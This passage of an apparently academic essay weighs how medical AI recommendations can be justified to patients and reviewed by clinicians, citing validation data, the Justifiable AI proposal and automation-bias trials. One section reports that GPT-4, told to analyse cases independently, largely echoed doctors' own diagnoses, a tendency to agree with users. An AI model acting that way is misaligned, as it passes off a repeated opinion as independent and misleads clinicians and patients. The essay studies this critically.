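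Finally, a program's benefit depends on what the doctor does with its output. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore apply computational reliabilism to the doctor and the program together. They start from complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases D when

L_team(D) < min[ L_human(D), L_AI(D) ].

Each L is a measure of error, so the team must do better than the doctor alone and better than the program alone. Ferrario and colleagues count past complementarity as one sign of reliability among others. Complementarity is only a relative measure, since a poor doctor and a poor program can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also covers all cases together, so it can hide a subgroup for which the team does worse. Ferrario and colleagues want developers to report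 how stable the results remain after updates.

This shows that validation has to be local, broken down by subgroup, and repeated, but not that doctors need to understand the model. Such validation involves considerably more than people mean when they call aspirin "proven."

### How much trial evidence there is

Few medical AI products have evidence of this quality. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for registered trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

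| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or other indirect outcomes, and only three concerned tools that guide treatment. Only nine reported any results by subgroup. Most of the devices reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which does not require a new trial.

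The count is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in FDA documents and did not look for unregistered studies, so they may have missed some. They also did not compare AI devices with devices that don't use AI, which may have similar gaps. Research is also growing quickly. *Beyond the Growth* (2025) identified 596 registered AI trials in 62 countries, 94% of them from 2020 or later. But even if Abulibdeh and colleagues missed most of the relevant trials, the great majority of authorised devices would still have none.

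The lack of outcome trials matters less for some devices than for others. Most of these products analyse medical images, and doctors can often check a suspected tumour with a biopsy. But Bob cannot learn from any later test how long Alice would have lived with the treatment she did not choose. A program that recommends treatments therefore needs randomised trials more than most devices do, and PETRUSHKA, the antidepressant tool, is unusual in having had a large one. The Validation View, applied strictly, would rule out many products now on sale, as would London's own demand for trials against usual care.

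### From a justified belief to a justified treatment

Suppose excellent trials supported Alice's program. Véliz and colleagues point out that a black-box diagnosis can justify a doctor's belief that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy, which also needs a moral justification.

Durán and Jongsma agree, and give their own example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never need them. Both groups believe the prediction and put safety first, but they act differently. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors and patients must still deliberate about a reliable result before they act on it.

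Véliz and colleagues doubt that people can always keep the two kinds of justification apart. When a black-box model recommends chemotherapy, the recommendation may already reflect a judgment about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. The doctor and patient cannot see that judgment, so they have little chance to dispute it. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma accept that how much weight black-box models should have in treatment decisions remains an open question.

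The difficulty lies in the meaning of "reliable". Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. A survival forecast can be checked against what happens, but "Palliative care is the best treatment for Alice" is neither true nor false until someone specifies what "best" means. On the made-up figures from earlier, the statement is true if "best" means the most QALYs and false if it means living to see the birth. A trial that measured QALYs would correctly find the program reliable. Greater accuracy would not help Alice, because the program has made no error about the outcome it was built to maximise.

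Durán recognizes that values enter into such standards. In his example, a community that regards blood transfusions as harmful may count anyone who has had one as unhealthy, whatever their measurements. Developers could treat a good fit with patients' values as a further indicator of reliability. But this would describe how well the program suits patients in general, and patients with the same prognosis, like Hal and Sal, may want opposite things.

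A supporter of the Validation View can reasonably reply that doctors should rely on the program only for forecasts and leave the weighing to Alice. If the program had a strong record of predicting survival, neither Bob nor Alice would need to know how it calculated them. This seems right for programs that display their forecasts, if the record covers patients like Alice, but it does not help with a program that gives only a recommendation.

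Holm also thinks that a model's output, however accurate, cannot settle a decision alone, because the decision also depends on the patient's values. He imagines a patient, Hannah, who would hate a certain treatment because it would stop her from doing something she loves. Holm argues that shared decisions give us a reason to require explanations of the model. His example supports the claim that accurate output is not enough better than it supports the need for explanations, since an explanation of the model may leave out what matters most to Hannah, as it could for Alice.

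## The view that a justification the patient can check is enough

Neither a program's good record nor an account of how it works need tell Alice or Hannah whether a treatment suits her. Muralidharan and colleagues think a patient is entitled to know this, and that a justification she can check would tell her. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A treatment decision should fit the patient's values and priorities, or come as close as the available options allow.
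2. The patient is entitled to understand why it fits.
3. A black-box recommendation does not help her understand this, even if she knows the model's target and its record.
4. An account of how the model reached its output usually does not help her either, because it answers a different question.
5. A sound chain of reasoning from the facts and her values to the treatment does help her, whether or not the model followed it.

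They conclude that developers should build systems that supply such reasoning, and that people should prefer these systems once they exist.

### The doctor who says "Trust me"

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a patient is owed more than good grounds to believe that her doctor has picked the best treatment for her. They imagine a doctor who recommends a treatment without discussing it. He tells his patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years and knows what she cares about. He is right, and she has good grounds to believe him because he knows her so well. They still find his conduct authoritarian, because he has taken over a decision about her body that belongs to her.

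The example separates three kinds of justification:

- Epistemic justification is what makes a belief reasonable, such as good evidence or a reliable source. The patient has it, because her doctor knows her well.
- Normative justification belongs to a decision that meets the relevant standard, which here is fit with the patient's values. The doctor's recommendation has it.
- Interpersonal justification is what one person gives another by setting out the reasons. The doctor has not given his patient any.

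Interpersonal justification need not contain any new facts. The patient may already know that she hates hospitals and that one of the treatments would keep her in the hospital for weeks. The doctor's job is then to connect the two.

This is why Muralidharan and colleagues do not think a good track record is enough. Even if trials showed that a program's recommendations nearly always suited the patients who received them, Alice would be in the same position as the patient who is told "Trust me".

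The example makes a convincing case against a doctor who keeps his reasons to himself. It gives weaker support to the claim that a patient must understand those reasons before treatment. She might reply that she does trust him and would rather not go into the details, and then relying on him would be her own decision. The second premise is therefore more plausible if it requires only that doctors offer their reasons.

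### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

The distinction between motivating and normative reasons, which comes from the philosophy of action, supports the fourth premise. Babic and colleagues, in their paper on justifiability, illustrate it with John, who suspects he has caught a blood-borne disease. He can't be bothered to see his doctor, so he donates blood for the first time because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His wish to find out is his motivating reason, the one that moved him to act. A normative reason counts for or against an action, whatever the person was thinking. The danger to people who might receive John's blood is a strong normative reason against donating it.

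A model has no motives, so an explanation of its output identifies the nearest equivalent, whatever led the model to produce it. A justification instead gives normative reasons. Suppose a program recommends palliative care to Hal, the patient who has settled his affairs, and LIME shows that it did so largely because he plays badminton. Muralidharan and colleagues point out that Hal cannot tell whether badminton stands in for something important or reflects a bias in the data. He might reject good advice because its basis looks silly.

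Suppose Hal learns from another program that chemotherapy causes tiredness, nausea, mouth sores and loss of appetite, and that few people would put up with these for six more months of life. Hal loves food and agrees. He now has a good reason to choose palliative care, and Muralidharan and colleagues think the badminton gives him little reason to change his mind. Critics object that a program could invent such reasons after the fact for any recommendation. But the example shows that a patient can learn nothing about his choice from a faithful explanation.

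An explanation can still help. If a program chose between treatments by forecasting survival, a faithful explanation of its choice would include the forecasts Alice needs for a justification.

### Machine paternalism and value-flexible AI

Muralidharan and colleagues use the term machine paternalism for the danger that black-box programs will bring back medicine in which patients have little say. Bob might try to avoid this by following the program only if its target matches what Alice wants. But Alice could have good reasons to accept a program's recommendation of palliative care even if the program maximises QALYs, and under this rule she would not learn of them.

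McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, had raised a similar worry about Watson for Oncology. She believed it ranked treatments by how long patients survive free of disease, a value that the patients had not chosen and might not notice. STAT reported that the rankings instead reflected the preferences of Watson's trainers, which patients had not chosen either. McDougall proposes value-flexible AI, which would rank treatments by each patient's values.

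Muralidharan and colleagues think this is a good idea but cannot go far enough. Capturing everything that might affect Alice's choice would require a questionnaire too long to use in practice, and her answers could go out of date. For example, a patient might not want six more months of suffering, then change her mind when she learns that her daughter is pregnant. A short standard form avoids these problems but misses what is particular to each patient. If a form only asked Alice how she weighs length of life against comfort, the program might assign equal value to a fifth month and a seventh month, even though only the seventh would let her see the birth.

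The dilemma was probably more serious before language models. A form could now ask Alice whether there is anything she hopes to live to see, and a language model could use her answer even if nobody had programmed it to consider grandchildren. A harder problem is that patients may not know which of their values matter until they see a treatment's downsides. Hal might not think to mention food on a form about cancer treatment, but he would recognise its importance when he read about mouth sores. This problem is a better argument for showing patients the reasons for a recommendation than the length of the questionnaire is.

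Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest measuring how such programs affect patients' autonomy by using value-congruence, which is how well the treatments patients choose match their values. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, materials that help patients compare their options. It could show whether a program leads to suitable choices, but not whether patients understand why the choices suit them, since the patients of a doctor who says "Trust me" and is always right would score perfectly.

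### How Justifiable AI would work

Muralidharan and colleagues propose to add a second program to the black-box model, and call the combination Justifiable AI. It would work like this:

1. Bob enters Alice's medical details and perhaps a rough outline of her values.
2. The primary model, which is a black box, recommends a treatment.
3. The secondary model, a language model, writes one or more justifications for that recommendation. Each one includes the values a patient would need to have for the treatment to be right for her.
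4. Bob checks that the medical claims fit Alice's case and established knowledge.
5. Alice compares the assumed values with her own. She looks for defeaters, which are facts that cancel the support a reason gives to a decision.
6. If at least one justification survives, perhaps after some changes, they can accept the recommendation. If none does, they reject it.

In Alice's case, the primary model again recommends palliative care, because it has no information about her granddaughter. The secondary model produces a single justification, that chemotherapy would extend her life by only six months and moderately reduce its quality. Bob finds that this fits the medical facts. Alice tells him she only wants to be there for the birth and will put up with moderate discomfort for that. Bob can now see that her wish defeats the justification. They set the recommendation aside, and Alice has chemotherapy.

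The word "only" implies that six months is not worth the discomfort. Once that assumption is in writing, Alice can reject it without having to anticipate it on a questionnaire. This is an attractive feature of the design, and it doesn't depend on how the primary model works.

McDougall would probably still object. She rejects the reply that doctor and patient can discuss Watson's list after it appears, because she thinks the patient's values should drive the ranking from the start. Alice likewise enters the process after the program has favoured a treatment, and she has to argue against that treatment. Justifiable AI could reduce this problem by presenting a case for each of the main treatments, without favouring one at the start.

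Alice also ends up with the treatment Bob would have chosen without the program. Hal's case is better evidence that the design could be useful, because there the reasons support the program's recommendation and show him something he might have overlooked.

### The bird-recognition system behind the proposal

Muralidharan and colleagues base the secondary model on work by Zeynep Akata, Lisa Anne Hendricks and others on programs that identify birds and give reasons for the identification. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes an early version. Its image classifier was 84% accurate on a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. A text model receives features of the photograph and the name of the predicted species, and writes a sentence. It might write that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointy yellow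 beak and a red eye. The red eye helps to distinguish the grebe from a Laysan albatross.

The text model learns to write sentences that resemble people's descriptions of the photograph and that also contain enough detail to identify the species. Training minimises

L_R − λ · E[ p(C | w) ].

L_R measures how badly the text model predicts the words that people wrote. In the other term, w is a sentence that the model produces, C is the correct species, and p(C | w) is the probability that a separate program gives to the correct species after reading only the sentence. E is the average over the sentences the model might produce, and λ sets how much this term counts. The formula does not reward the text model for matching how the classifier recognised the bird.

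For medicine, Muralidharan and colleagues would replace the photograph with symptoms, test results, history and some information about the patient's preferences. They would replace the species with treatments, and the secondary model would use what is known about the costs and likely effects of each treatment.

The bird results give some reason for caution. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photographs, from 1 (best) to 5. The full system had an average rank of 2.78. A version that received only the species name, and never the photograph, came next with 2.92. So the experts found a generic description almost as convincing as one written for the bird in the picture. A secondary model might likewise write a persuasive case for palliative care that has little to do with Alice.

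Hendricks and colleagues also gave the text model the wrong species name for some photographs, and it described colours the birds did not have. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) warn that such a model may mention a feature because it is common in the species, even if the photograph does not show it. They therefore added a checking model, which splits candidate sentences into phrases such as "red beak" and looks for each phrase in the photograph. It then picks the best match to the photograph from the sentences that are fluent enough. The checker learns from pairs of sentences, one true and one with a detail changed, such as a black head in place of a red one.

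Nobody seems to have built the medical version, which Muralidharan and Savulescu still called hypothetical in March 2026, but some of the parts exist. Muralidharan and colleagues would add a secondary model to Meier and colleagues' algorithm for ethical decisions in hospitals, in which users can change the weight of each moral principle. Babic and colleagues cite a few early papers on how to put justifications into practice. Of the systems on trial, TrustedMDT gives specialists a rationale to review, and in PETRUSHKA, patients report which side effects matter most to them. Current language models can readily write an argument for a treatment, so the hard part is making sure the argument is medically correct.

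### Where the medical facts come from

The 2024 argument assumes that the AI can be reliable about the facts. But the crucial fact in Alice's case, the six extra months, appears in the secondary model's text, and the primary model may never have estimated how long she would live with either treatment. If so, the secondary model must have taken the figure from somewhere else, such as published trials, or made it up.

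Suppose the primary model has learned that patients like Alice gain only two months from chemotherapy, a pattern doctors do not know about, and therefore recommends palliative care. The secondary model's text is based on published averages and gives the gain as six months. Bob has read the same trials and finds this plausible. Alice wants to live to see her granddaughter born, so she rejects palliative care and has chemotherapy, but she dies before the birth. She and Bob have both done what the design requires. But they rejected the recommendation without learning what it was based on, and in this case the primary model's prediction was more accurate than the figure Bob found plausible.

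Alice can use her values to decide what to do if chemotherapy would give her enough time without too heavy a burden, but she depends on Bob to judge whether it would. Her check is therefore only as good as his. Bob can compare some claims, such as the stage of her cancer, with her record, much as the bird checker compares phrases with a photograph. But her record doesn't show how many months she would gain, so he can only ask whether the figure is plausible for patients like her.

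The sixth step also needs more support. One good justification may be enough to accept a treatment if nothing defeats it. But the failure of every justification on the list is a good reason to reject the treatment only if the list contains all the important ones. Alice's list has only one justification. Perhaps chemotherapy would cause her severe rather than moderate discomfort, and she would have chosen palliative care if she had known. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest having the secondary model write several justifications, which would help, but Bob and Alice still could not be sure the list was complete.

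A safer design would take the forecasts from a separately tested survival model. The secondary model would have to use those figures, show how uncertain they are, and explain what they mean for someone with Alice's hopes. Bob would rely on proven accuracy for the forecasts, in line with the Validation View, and Alice would use the justification to weigh them. This seems the most defensible version of the proposal, though it gives up the idea that a justification could make up for not knowing what a recommendation is based on.

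### How the position has changed

Julian Savulescu co-wrote each of the main statements of this view, with various colleagues, but the statements do not all agree. In *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, an earlier essay, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu relied on the doctor to check the justification. Their example was the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. They thought that a secondary model required to justify treating asthmatics less aggressively might write medical nonsense, and that a trained doctor would notice this and take it as a sign that the primary model had gone wrong. The 2024 paper shifted the emphasis to the patient and her values. It left open whether justifications should replace transparency, meaning access to how the model works, or only add to it.

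Two of its authors then defended transparency for doctors. In *Critical Engagement*, Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025) imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to have a genetic disposition to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She changes her mind and is better informed when she treats later patients. Lim and colleagues present this as one benefit to weigh against others, such as the greater accuracy a black box might offer.

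They also ask why hospitals would not use the secondary model as the primary model if it could reason soundly and catch the primary model's mistakes. One possible answer is that forecasting accurately and arguing about treatments are different skills. A neural network trained on thousands of patient records may be better at forecasting, while a language model may be better at relating the forecasts to Alice's hopes. But this brings back the problem of the six months, because the language model would be arguing for a recommendation without access to the basis for it.

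In March 2026, Muralidharan and Savulescu went much further and argued that a system that provides justifications does not also need to be transparent. People want transparency so that decisions will be fair, and so that they can challenge decisions, plan around them, and trust the people who make them. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifications serve all these purposes at least as well. For example, a patient who wants to challenge a recommendation has to show that the treatment is wrong for her, and the model's calculations do not settle that.

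They can say something similar about the doctor in *Critical Engagement*. A good justification would have identified the genetic disposition directly rather than through ethnicity. This works if the disposition is already in the medical literature. If the primary model has found a pattern that nobody has described, the secondary model cannot report it, and doctors could discover it only by studying the primary model or its data. So justifications may replace transparency for many purposes, but probably not for learning from the model.

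A month later, Savulescu published another defence of justification, this time with Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen. Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a reliable model without understanding it, as long as there is an acceptable ethical justification for the benefits and harms of using it. But they conclude that justifications should generally not be automated. They argue that training data cannot determine which ethical principle should take priority, and that a model that learns what most people think may learn something wrong, as it would in a society where most people approved of slavery.

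This objection is stronger against some uses than others. When hospitals decide who gets a scarce kidney, somebody has to choose between principles such as helping the sickest and saving the most years of life, and no single patient's values can settle that choice. In Alice's case, the secondary model only has to state what she would need to value for palliative care to be right for her, and she decides whether she does. Babic and colleagues could accept this as drafting rather than moral judgment, although even a draft can influence her by what it leaves out.

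Another of their arguments also counts against automation here. They suggest that writing a justification can improve a decision because it makes the person deciding stop and think. If a language model writes the justification, Bob may only skim it. But if Bob has to write it himself, he can justify palliative care only with reasons he can find, and he would be back to using the program as Chan's "co-pilot".

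## Whether a clinician's review can stand in for the patient's understanding

Alice's check of a justification is only as reliable as Bob's check of its medical claims, so it may seem simpler to rely on Bob alone and treat the program as another of his tools. The case for doing so depends on what patients may reasonably take on trust and whether clinicians notice when a program gives bad advice.

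### The clinician as second reader

Wadden (2024), in *Naming and Diffusing the Understanding Objection in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence*, defends such an arrangement against what the paper calls the Understanding Objection. According to this objection, neither a black-box system nor one that displays all its workings seems compatible with informed consent. Patients cannot give informed consent on the basis of a black-box recommendation because nobody can help them understand it. But a fully transparent system would give them more detail than they could use, and it might also be less accurate or expose private data.

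Wadden replies that the dilemma leaves out the clinician, and borrows a solution from radiology, where two people often read the same scan. The AI would read the scan first. A clinician would then examine the scan with the AI's findings as a guide, make the decision, and explain it to the patient in terms she can follow. The clinician should question the findings even when they look right. Wadden argues that the patient could not be the only human in the loop, because a black box without a clinician gives her nothing she could understand.

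The order of reading matters. Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens found a problem with having a doctor read first and an algorithm then check her work. A wrong result from the algorithm can make an expert doubt a sound judgment, and a novice may simply give in. Doctors may also defer to protect themselves, since a doctor who overrules the algorithm and turns out to be wrong could face a malpractice claim. Wadden thinks most of this pressure disappears if the algorithm reads first, because the clinician is then checking it.

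That seems too optimistic. In either order, the hospital has a record that the doctor departed from the AI's advice, and a lawyer could use it against her. Reading the AI's findings first may also influence how she interprets the scan. Radiologists can avoid this by not telling the second reader what the first concluded, but Wadden notes that hospitals mostly use that method for teaching, research and quality control.

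A more serious difficulty is that Wadden's reply works only if the second reader can understand the reasons for the particular diagnosis. A radiologist often can, because she has the same scan and may see a tumour once the AI has pointed to it. But Wadden also counts it as a benefit that AI can use information a human could not have seen, and in those cases the second reader can't find the reasons. Bob is closer to this position, because he can read Alice's record but can't tell from it how many months chemotherapy would give her.

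### Taking the doctor's word

Patients already accept most medical facts on testimony, that is, because someone has told them. Alice has not seen the cancer cells from her biopsy. She believes Bob, and Bob believes the pathologist. Wadden points out that doctors obtain consent this way when they use complex blood tests or genetic assays.

The comparison with AI is fair, but Bob could be telling Alice one of two things. With a blood test, he usually hasn't checked the result himself and is vouching for the laboratory, whose methods other people have validated. If he vouches for the program in the same way, she is relying on its record, as the Validation View recommends, and his review adds nothing. If he tells her that he has looked into her case and agrees with the program, she has a second opinion in favour of palliative care.

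That second opinion is useful to Alice only if Bob might have disagreed with the algorithm. Ankolekar, in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, warns that a clinician who has already deferred to an algorithm may pass on its conclusion rather than his own assessment. Alice would then mistake a repeated opinion for an independent one.

Some made-up figures illustrate how much it matters whether Bob reviews carefully. Suppose the program is right about the medical question for 80 of every 100 patients like Alice. If Bob is careful, he accepts 90% of its right recommendations and 30% of its wrong ones, which gives 72 right and 6 wrong. A recommendation he signs off on then has a 72/78, or about 92%, chance of being right, up from 80% without his review. If Bob is deferential, he accepts 95% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives 76 right and 16 wrong. The chance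 is then only about 83%, and Alice can't tell from his signature whether he was careful or deferential.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of checking it oneself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

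The doctors with faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the second group. These averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation, since half of the cases contained no error and, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without AI than with a mixture of good and bad recommendations.

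Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* and found that AI helped overall. They gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches medical texts and cites sources, and could change their own. The researchers did not plant errors because the model already made enough. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

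Chanda and colleagues then looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physicians usually kept their own answer (64.6% of these decisions), but they gave up a correct answer about a third of the time.

A doctor who agrees with wrong advice might have made the same mistake unaided, so agreement is not always automation bias. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* by running an AI assistant in the background even when the doctor could not see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. They had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not.

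When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it, and 38.8% of the time if not. Much of the agreement would therefore have happened even if the doctor had not seen the suggestion. The study was small enough that the difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, though the finding about wrong suggestions does not favor its product.

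Earlier experiments had produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that very experienced radiologists were accurate 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

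Experience helps, but it is not enough. Wrong advice also does harm when compared with no AI, not just with right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals much less accurate than they were without AI. It adds that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. If this holds for treatment decisions, Bob is most likely to defer on survival, the question that matters most to Alice.

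Some evidence from real patients points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a specialist's appointment. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and did little better than chance. They conclude that the doctors were not simply adopting its text. This is weaker evidence that the doctors checked the chatbot's output, because doctors who already agreed with it, or ignored it, would have left similar notes.

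### When reasons help a reviewer

Justifiable AI would give Bob written reasons to examine, and he might catch more mistakes with them than with a recommendation alone. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

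Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points above the group without AI and 7.2 points above the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors, but their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 support a more limited conclusion. A range in the table means that the rate differed depending on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct.

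| What the radiologists saw | Agreed when GPT-4 was right | Agreed when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The step-by-step reasoning made radiologists more willing to accept right diagnoses, but no better at rejecting wrong ones than radiologists who had seen almost no reasons. It looks protective only when compared with the list of five, which made wrong diagnoses much more persuasive, perhaps because a list seems complete and discourages people from thinking of alternatives. Each format included only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so these rates could change with other cases. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, which may account for part of the gain.

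When GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis with a faulty step-by-step explanation, 94.0% of radiologists' answers still matched the diagnosis. The radiologists may have already known the answer and not needed the explanation. Or they may have judged the conclusion and paid little attention to the argument. If so, clinicians who are supposed to review a model's reasoning could also miss a bad argument for a wrong conclusion.

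Citations can mislead in a similar way. In the dermatology study, physicians had to say whether each source supported CORA's answer, whatever they thought of the answer. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34.0% if none did. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA, but in 8 of 23 if one did.

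CORA was right for 92.9% of questions with a supporting source and 65.8% of the others, so the citations were useful evidence. Physicians therefore have good reason to trust answers with a supporting source more, but doing so makes the errors among those answers harder to catch. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random, so part of the difference may have another cause. For example, a physician who was already unsure of her own answer might have been more willing to see support for CORA's.

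Older studies also disagree about whether explanations help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions from language models, summarises two discouraging ones. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians diagnosed written cases with help from an AI whose recommendations were systematically biased. The bias made the clinicians less accurate, even when they were shown visual explanations. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained significant errors.

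In a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, however, explanations helped radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The AI either gave only its prediction or also highlighted the parts of the image the prediction was based on. Hatherley and colleagues report that the highlighting made the radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and that they followed more of the right predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones.

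A likely reason for the difference is that a radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and judge whether it contains a lesion. Most diagnoses also require inferring what is wrong with the patient from what the image shows, and highlighting doesn't help anyone check that inference. Reasons would then help a reviewer reject bad advice mainly when they point to something she can check herself. Reasons that only make the advice sound better supported make reviewers more likely to agree with it, whether it is good or bad.

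Bob could check the stage of Alice's cancer himself, but he could not check the claim that chemotherapy would give her six months. If a justification cited a real trial for that figure, he would be in much the same position as the dermatologists who saw a relevant source cited for a wrong answer.

### Deciding before the AI and other remedies

Having the dermatologists commit to a judgment before they saw CORA's may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. They still gave up about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so we can't tell whether committing early made a difference.

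Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, as Wadden recommends, and the rest answered first. In both groups the AI could then compare the two analyses and point out disagreements. Doctors scored 75% with ordinary references alone, 82% when they answered first, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first.

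The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. This gives some support to Wadden's order, but not for Wadden's reason. GPT-4 was usually right, so doctors gained by being influenced early. The researchers planted no errors, and with a worse program the same influence could have lowered the scores.

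The trial also found an unexpected problem with letting the doctor go first. Doctors in that group pasted their answers into the program, which had instructions to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the doctor had gone first, against 3% of the others. Everett and colleagues link this to language models' tendency to agree with their users. If Bob wants a real second opinion, he should write down his view before he sees the program's and keep it from the program.

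Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, together with a score and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. The light showed the average rating from three other language models. The doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

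This is the best evidence for any remedy so far, because the trial tested it against planted errors. But the light gives the doctor more advice from machines, and it is less useful if the other models make the same mistakes. If all the models learned from similar texts, the other three are less likely to spot an error that ChatGPT made by itself than one that a researcher inserted into a good answer. The light would also be hard to produce for Alice's program if the program's recommendations rest on a pattern that no published text describes.

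Training alone seems to offer limited protection, since all the doctors in the 2025 Pakistani trial had completed the course. Wadden discusses a proposal by Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel to require a second doctor's opinion when an AI contradicts a doctor's initial diagnosis. This would catch some errors if the second doctor did not know which opinion was the AI's, but no second opinion would be required when the first doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong diagnosis.

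### When a review does harm

A reviewer can also reject good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and, on average, did not perform better with them. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, when the two often overlap. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

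Several of the trials fit this pattern. In Everett and colleagues' study, GPT-4 alone scored 87%, slightly above both groups of doctors who used it, though the differences were too small to be conclusive. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists. With step-by-step reasoning, it was right in 80% of cases, and radiologists accepted more than 90% of those correct diagnoses. They also rejected about 70% of the wrong ones, but often didn't find the right diagnosis themselves. Their overall accuracy stayed below 80%, so they must have found it in fewer than two-fifths of the cases that GPT-4 got wrong.

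The careful Bob from the earlier example shows how a better program can make his review worse for patients. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones he overrules, and r the share of right ones he overrules. If there are only two treatments, so that overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right one, his review reduces errors when

e · c > (1 − e) · r.

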